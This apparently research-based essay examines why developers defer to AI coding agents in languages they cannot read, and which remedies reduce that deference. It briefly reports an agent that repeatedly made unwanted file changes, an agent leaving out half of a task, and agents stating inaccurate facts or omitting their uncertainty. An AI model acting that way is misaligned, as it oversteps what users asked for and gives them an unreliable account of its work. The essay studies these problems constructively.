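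Longer-term evidence comes from competitive programming. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe who used AI, and instead looked for a pattern that AI use would probably produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections.

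After ChatGPT's release, users whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. There was no significant link among users who had also qualified for major contests that prohibit AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, the ICPC for students, a shift towards the pattern was associated with somewhat higher team scores.

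Yao explains the results by proposing that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to support practice, and that contests without AI select the second group. The results fit this explanation, but a careful programmer could show the same pattern without using AI. Codeforces doesn't supervise its contests, so some users may have raised their ratings with AI, which would hide any loss of skill.

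*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this kind of research and finds both harms and benefits to learning. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In a supervised trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that AI access raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the AI for explanations gained the most, while those who had it write their text lost their gains once access ended.

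The evidence suggests that learning depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves, and a developer who relies on an agent wholesale by definition does little of the thinking about the code. The evidence doesn't show that every developer who relies on an agent stops learning, and Fan concludes that it doesn't yet support a claim about whole populations.

People may also avoid the practice that would make them less reliant. In early trials of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did.

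METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that some experienced open-source developers didn't want to work without AI. Its experiment, which began in August 2025, randomly allowed or prohibited AI on tasks that developers chose from their own projects. Some developers declined to take part for this reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that prohibited it. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

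METR attributes the developers' reluctance to work without AI mainly to how much time they expected it to save. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The reluctance therefore doesn't show that they had lost the ability to work alone. These developers had a median of ten years' experience and knew their projects. A developer with the same preference who has never learned Rust would have no earlier skill in it to return to.

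### How small risks add up

If each accepted change has a probability p of hiding a serious fault, and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Accepted changes | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

At a fault rate of 1% per change, a developer has good reason to expect any particular change to be sound, but also to expect at least one fault among 200 accepted changes. The formula includes accepted faults that someone later finds and repairs, so the chance that one remains may be lower.

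The faults are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misunderstands a library will probably misuse it each time. Suppose the 200 changes fall into 20 groups of ten, and a false assumption spoils either every change in a group or none. Each change still has a 1% chance of a fault, and the expected number of faulty changes is still two, but the chance of at least one falls from 87% to 18%. When faults do occur, they affect about 11 changes on average, compared with about two if faults were independent. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that something is wrong and understates how many changes are faulty when something is.

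Faults with a common cause can be easier to repair if someone recognizes that cause. A Rust programmer might find the false assumption in one place and search for it elsewhere, but a developer who doesn't know Rust may see 11 failures as unrelated.

Changes can also conflict even when each works alone. One change might save the time of an order in London time, and another might read it as New York time. Fifty changes form 1,225 pairs, and 200 changes form 19,900. If each pair independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious conflict, the chance of at least one would rise from about 12% with 50 changes to about 86% with 200. Most changes in a real program never interact, so these figures only illustrate why risk can grow faster than the number of changes. Someone who understands the whole program is best placed to notice such conflicts.

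Repeatedly accepting changes also strengthens the case for learning the language. In the earlier example with a loss of 40 hours per defect, a developer who accepted a change unchecked lost 2 hours on average, while an expert who checked her own change reduced the total to 0.9. Becoming an expert to save 1.1 hours on one change would not be worthwhile. Over 200 changes, however, she would save 220 hours, enough to justify several weeks of study if she could learn the language that quickly. A developer who considers each change separately can therefore make 200 decisions that all look reasonable and still lose more time than she would have by learning the language.

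### Prototypes

Relying on an agent for the whole project is often acceptable for a prototype, because the developer plans to throw the code away. If she wants to know whether customers like a new order form, she can have an agent build one in any language, show it to ten people and delete it. Nobody needs to repair it, and an unnoticed defect matters only if it changes what she learns from the test.

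That last condition is stricter for some prototypes than for others. A mock-up of a form can contain many faults and still show whether people like it. A prototype built to find out whether Rust is fast enough for the order service can produce a misleading result if the agent left out half the work. She would need to check that result even though she will discard the code.

Temporary code can do permanent damage if it can access real customer records, passwords or a company's payment account. A prototype should therefore use invented data and run where it can't reach anything valuable. If the developer publishes it, strangers can use it too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that people who build applications entirely through conversation may be unable to review the code, and recommends secure default settings and automatic checks before publication.

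Successful prototypes are the most likely to stay in use. Customers like the form, so the shop starts taking real orders with it, and the reasons for accepting the code unread no longer hold. It would help if the developer decided in advance what ends the prototype stage, such as the first real customer or the first stored address. At that point, she can have someone review the code, rebuild it in a language she knows, or abandon it.

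### Whether better agents change the answer

Better agents substantially reduce the risk per change, but people may respond by accepting more changes. Accepting 2,000 changes with a 0.1% risk each carries almost the same overall risk as accepting 200 with a 1% risk each.

A developer's ability to repair a program matters less when agents can do it reliably. Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions offers some support for relying on agents. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Under a looser definition that included partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

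Expertise in the task made a bigger difference than occupation. Anthropic used a model to rate users' expertise in the task from their transcripts, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would count as a beginner. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices abandoned the work 19% of the time and the others 5% to 7%. The ratings depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have lowered the user's rating.

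Anthropic's definition also treats an accountant as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a Python script must enforce, even if she has never used Python. Knowing the problem well may therefore make up for much of what a user doesn't know about the language. The shop owner knows what an order should cost and would notice a wrong total. She is less likely to notice that two customers who order at the same moment can buy the same last item, because that fault depends on how the code handles simultaneous requests.

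Programmers rely completely on compilers, though few can read the machine code a compiler produces, and hardly anyone would call that automation bias. A sufficiently reliable agent might deserve similar trust. However, a compiler follows published rules to translate a precise program that the developer can read. An agent starts from a request in ordinary language, which leaves many decisions open, and the finished code is often the only complete record of those decisions. Even an agent that never made a programming mistake could build something other than what the developer meant, and a developer who can't read the code can find out only by testing the cases they think of.

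## What reduces unwarranted deference

A developer new to Go may approve an agent's download code that has no time limit because she never looked at the code, because she looked but didn't think of time limits, or because she thought of them but couldn't test for one. Making her look at the code addresses only the first cause. Most experiments have tested remedies on people who could have done the task without help, so the results apply only partly to a developer who couldn't.

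### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three, which required participants to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to see it. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. The table shows what the 199 participants did when the AI was wrong.

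| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI. It increased correct answers by 0.66 standard deviations and reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions by 0.36 standard deviations.

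Over all questions, though, forcing made no difference (57% of ingredients right, compared with 56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (roughly 67%, compared with 72%). If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. That could still be worthwhile for payment code, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless doubt, but it probably isn't for every change from a reliable agent.

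Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5) and were slightly less keen to use them often, though the latter difference wasn't significant. The more people liked a system, the worse they tended to do when its AI was wrong, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings may end up with the least protective ones.

The benefit also depended partly on personality. Both people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't got better at picking the ingredient. Only those who enjoy it clearly improved at the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute, going from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong.

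A 2025 experiment with partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning for the user to fill in, had a more worrying result for newcomers. According to the summary in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason independently and otherwise relied on the AI. Buçinca's participants knew something about food, but a developer who has never used `http.Get` can only guess when made to commit to an answer on whether it needs a time limit.

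It may work better to ask developers questions they can answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to mental load. Doing both may not have helped, and may even have done harm. In separate interviews, 12 other people found the what-if question more helpful, which is another sign that users' preferences are a poor guide to what works.

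Nobody in that experiment reviewed code, but the question suits someone new to a language. A newcomer to Go who is shown a plan to fetch exchange rates every hour could notice the assumption that the other company's server always responds. She needs only everyday experience of websites to notice this, and she can then have the agent test the assumption.

Some evidence also comes from programming. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which beginners had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received AI-generated code, which kept them engaged and prevented passive copying. However, the aim was to teach, and professionals with deadlines may not tolerate this requirement.

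People may also stop thinking about a prompt they see every day. De Jong compares this to computer warnings that users dismiss automatically, and notes that most studies of these methods lasted a single session. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and recommends adding friction only where overreliance is likely, for instance on large changes. A developer's first use of a library would be another sensible place to add it. Teams would need to count the defects reviewers catch, because a fall in approvals could just mean that the prompt annoyed people.

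### Showing where the doubt is

An AI can also prompt people to check by admitting that it is unsure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was worded "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages move in steps of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses, but the differences are far too large to be explained by the small sample.

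An AI's hedges can help people make more accurate decisions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cites an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with an AI's help. When the AI hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

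An agent's hedges are useful only if they appear more often on faulty code than on sound code. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and the agent hedges on 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 15 changes, six of them faulty, which a newcomer could send to a colleague who knows the library. If each review takes 1.5 hours and catches 80% of defects, reviewing those 15 takes 22.5 hours and finds about five faults. Reviewing all 100 would take 150 hours and find eight. If the agent hedged on every change, the newcomer could not use its hedges to choose which ones to send.

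Having the agent flag its doubts is one of the few remedies that don't require the developer to understand the code. But it depends on those doubts being well placed, and an agent won't flag its own false assumptions.

Whether highlighting doubtful code helps programmers can depend on how that code is chosen. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 programmers worked with AI code completions. Some completions had no highlighting, some had highlights on the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model had been least likely to generate, and some had highlights on the tokens that a second model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting likely edits made programmers faster and their edits more targeted, but highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over no highlighting.

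A likely reason is that a model can split its probability between two equally good variable names, yet assign a high probability to a function call that is wrong for the job. `http.Get(url)` is among the most common ways to make a web request in Go, so highlighting improbable tokens would probably leave it unmarked. Neither kind of highlighting can mark a missing setting.

*HiLDe* (2025) describes a tool that adds alternatives to the highlights. When the model is uncertain at a point where the choice affects what the program does, the programmer can see other versions and a short explanation of how they differ. In a test on security-related tasks, 18 programmers wrote code with significantly fewer vulnerabilities using the tool than they did with an ordinary completion assistant. The alternatives can alert a newcomer to decisions she often wouldn't know existed. Showing alternatives was practical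 because the tool completed code a piece at a time. An agent that returns 2,000 lines would have to pick out the few decisions that matter.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Confident explanations persuade people whether or not the code is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations also increased people's reliance on AI answers to questions, whether those answers were correct or incorrect. But people relied less on the incorrect answers when the AI gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

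*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the ease of accepting its answer. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use. When the maze was easy, people could check the answer nearly as well without an explanation, and having one made little difference. Overreliance also depended on how much money people could earn by being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking easier.

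By that standard, most of what an agent writes about its code is a poor explanation. A paragraph on how the exchange-rate program handles network errors is about as hard for a newcomer to verify as the code. She can take a minute to check a link to the sentence about timeouts in Go's documentation, or a recorded run in which a test server accepts the connection but sends nothing, and the program is still waiting five minutes later.

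The recorded run also turns a silent defect into a visible failure, and participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues rarely had trouble noticing visible failures. In their earlier interviews, one person said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. But someone still has to think of testing what happens when a server never replies. A team could have a person who knows what goes wrong write a standard set of such tests once, then run it on all code that uses a network.

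*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* cites studies in which non-expert programmers used plain-language explanations to understand and fix AI-generated code, particularly when the explanations clarified jargon and showed what the code did as it ran. Splitting a spreadsheet calculation into helper columns also made mistakes easier to diagnose. Similarly, a developer who can't read Rust can still see that a subtotal of £20 is wrong for three items at £10 each.

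Showing more than one answer can also help. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues in which people who saw several AI answers, some of them inconsistent, relied on the AI less and understood the material better. For code, this means having the agent make several attempts and comparing them. The comparison won't expose a mistake that all the attempts share.

### What an agent could tell a newcomer

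Agents can't rely on developers to ask the right questions about a library they don't know. When an agent finishes the exchange-rate program, its closing message could report:

- which conditions it hasn't tested, such as a server that accepts the connection and never replies
- which default settings the program depends on, above all the lack of an overall time limit
- which version of Go or of a library the project uses, and whether the agent read that version's documentation or worked from its training

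Dhanorkar and colleagues make similar suggestions, such as having tools show defaults and constraints early and display proposed tests beside the changes. They based these suggestions on interviews and didn't test them.

The most direct evidence comes from one coding session. Of the 14 engineers whom Bappy and colleagues watched, only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the code trusted a user ID sent in the request, which would let anyone edit another person's profile. The other asked the agent, after the first fix was done, whether any security concerns remained. The agent's answer included attacks that flood a server with traffic, which the engineer admitted not having considered. Any developer can ask that question, even without the security knowledge needed to spot the user ID problem, and an agent could raise remaining concerns unprompted.

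One success can't show how often this works, and self-review is weakest when the agent has made a false assumption. The agent's report would be more trustworthy if the software around the model compiled part of it from the log, such as which documentation the agent opened, which tests it ran and which versions it installed. The report would also have to be short, because a developer who gets 40 default settings with every change will soon stop reading them.

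Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their models' behavior that bear on this problem. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Its example is someone who wants help with a coding task but may not want to learn to code, though it notes that some people do. It also asks Claude to be open about how confident it is and about what it did and didn't do. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to consider how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Its rules on dependence mainly concern emotional reliance.

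A model that followed either document closely would mention the missing time limit to someone about to run the program for a business, provided it knew about the default. Little research has measured whether models do follow them in unfamiliar code. *Between the Commits* (2026) comes closest, analyzing one program that Claude wrote entirely. Claude's statements were accurate 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 91.1% when it explained an existing mechanism, 89.3% when it diagnosed a cause and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. Roughly one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy.

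Those figures measure accuracy, but a model can be wrong and still comply with both documents if it says it is unsure. The figures do suggest where Claude should hedge most. There is little evidence on hedging itself, and most of it is discouraging. de Jong cites a review in which Steyvers and Peters argue that language models tend not to express uncertainty. In the sessions that Bappy and colleagues observed, the agent gave no sign that security-critical code was riskier than routine code. But that agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which neither document covers and is now well out of date.

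An agent also has to decide whether to teach or just write the code. A developer who needs one script to rename some files gains little from a lesson on the library it uses. If she is about to build a whole service on that library, an explanation of how it fails could save her many times the effort of reading it, especially since people who ask questions about generated code seem to learn more than those who only accept it. The agent usually can't tell from a single request which she needs, but it can ask once, at the start of a project, how well she knows the library and whether she wants to learn it. In 2025 Anthropic added an optional learning style to Claude Code, in which the agent leaves some small pieces of code for the developer to write, though the developers who would gain most from it may be the least likely to turn it on.

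### Rules for teams

Teams can protect themselves even if the developer doesn't learn anything and the agent doesn't disclose anything. Many developers already want a person to keep the final say. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work. In 74% of 1,535 responses about particular tasks, developers would accept AI work only if a person approved it before it took effect, or wanted less AI involvement than that. In another 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless someone stopped it, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

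Developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to give up the required approval, with odds about 20% higher for each standard deviation of perceived demand. Greater AI experience and risk tolerance were similarly associated with this willingness, while years in software engineering made no clear difference. These are stated preferences from one company, and the survey didn't cover unfamiliar languages. But if heavy demands make people more willing to drop approval, it makes sense for teams to set their approval rules before a deadline approaches.

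Required approval doesn't help much if the person approving can't judge the code. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of developers who keep their title but can no longer follow what they approve. They recommend that developers answer for how they reviewed a change as well as for the result. A newcomer to Go could then write that she ran the program with yesterday's rates but didn't review the Go code. That is more useful to a colleague than a bare approval because it shows what nobody has checked.

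Teams can require someone who knows the language to review unfamiliar code, and they can automate this rule. GitHub, for example, can require approval from named people whenever a change touches files of a certain type, such as Go files. Unfamiliar libraries are harder to detect this way because the code that calls them sits in ordinary files. But projects usually list their libraries in one place, and teams can require approval from a suitable person whenever that list changes. That person can then review a library when it first enters the project, which is when it is easiest to reject, but the rule won't catch later misuse of the library.

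No experiment has measured how many silent defects a rule requiring expert review prevents. The case for the rule rests on the value of expertise in other kinds of review, and the student pairs in Skitka's flight task suggest that a second person without special knowledge may add nothing. The rule also requires experts with time to spare. In a team with one Rust programmer and ten people whose agents write Rust, it will either slow everyone down or turn that programmer's approval into a formality.

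Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't reduce deference, but it does reduce the harm that deference can cause. One engineer in the study by Bappy and colleagues had removed an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. Another preferred to review each change separately instead of accepting a batch. Both had developed these habits without guidance from their employers. The habits take time, and people grow less vigilant over many separate approvals.

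Keeping changes small and reversible may be the most worthwhile measure for a team without an expert. In the earlier example, accepting a change unchecked lost 20 hours on average if a defect did 400 hours of damage. Suppose the team releases each change to a few customers first, keeps backups and can restore the old version in minutes, and that this limits the damage to 40 hours. The average loss then falls to 2 hours, which saves 18 hours per change. That is more than the expert's check saved, and nobody has to understand the code. It works only for harm that someone notices in time and can undo. A password leak can't be undone, and a price that is wrong by a penny may go unnoticed.

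### Which remedies developers have tried

Few of these remedies have been tested on programmers, and fewer still on code that the programmers weren't equipped to judge.

| Remedy | What it helps a newcomer do | Main cost | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking before accepting | Look at all | Time, annoyance, and less effect with repetition | Meal choices, writing tasks, beginners learning to program |
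| Hedged wording | Decide what to send to an expert | Useless if the agent hedges on everything | Medical and general questions |
| Highlighting likely edits | Look in the right place | Misses whatever the code leaves out | 30 programmers using code completion |
| Showing alternatives | Notice that there was a decision | More to read | 18 programmers on security tasks |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Interpret the evidence | Effort to produce them | Mazes |
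| Security prompts and warnings | Suspect a known risk | Someone has to foresee the risk | Developers given insecure AI code |
| A list of untested conditions and defaults | Suspect a particular fault | Only as good as the agent's knowledge | One developer who asked for it |
| Review by someone who knows the language | Hand over the judgement | The expert's time | None with agents' code |
| Limited permissions and reversible changes | Survive a mistake | Slower work | None on deference |

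Serafini and colleagues' test of security prompts probably comes closest to the situation of a developer who can't judge an agent's code. According to Bappy and colleagues, who cite the study, the researchers gave developers ChatGPT answers manipulated to be insecure. The developers often trusted these answers, including advice to use MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data that is unsafe for passwords. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. A developer can act on a warning about MD5 without knowing why it is unsafe, so this remedy should suit newcomers well, although it covers only risks that someone has already written down.

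### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias directly, though it will rarely apply to coding agents. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Writing software isn't on the list, so an ordinary coding agent falls outside Article 14 even if its user can't read the code it produces. If a company uses an agent to build a system that ranks job applicants, the finished system is high-risk, but the agent generally isn't. A tool that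 employers use to evaluate developers' performance could be covered, because the Act lists that purpose separately.

Dhanorkar and colleagues overstate the law for most use of coding agents when they describe human oversight as turning from a best practice into a strict legal mandate for engineering organizations. The mandate isn't yet in force even for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

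Where Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it requires more than awareness of automation bias. Such awareness only partly protected the students in Skitka's flight task. The Act separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A software team could adopt the same rule for code in languages most of its members can't read, even if the law doesn't require it.
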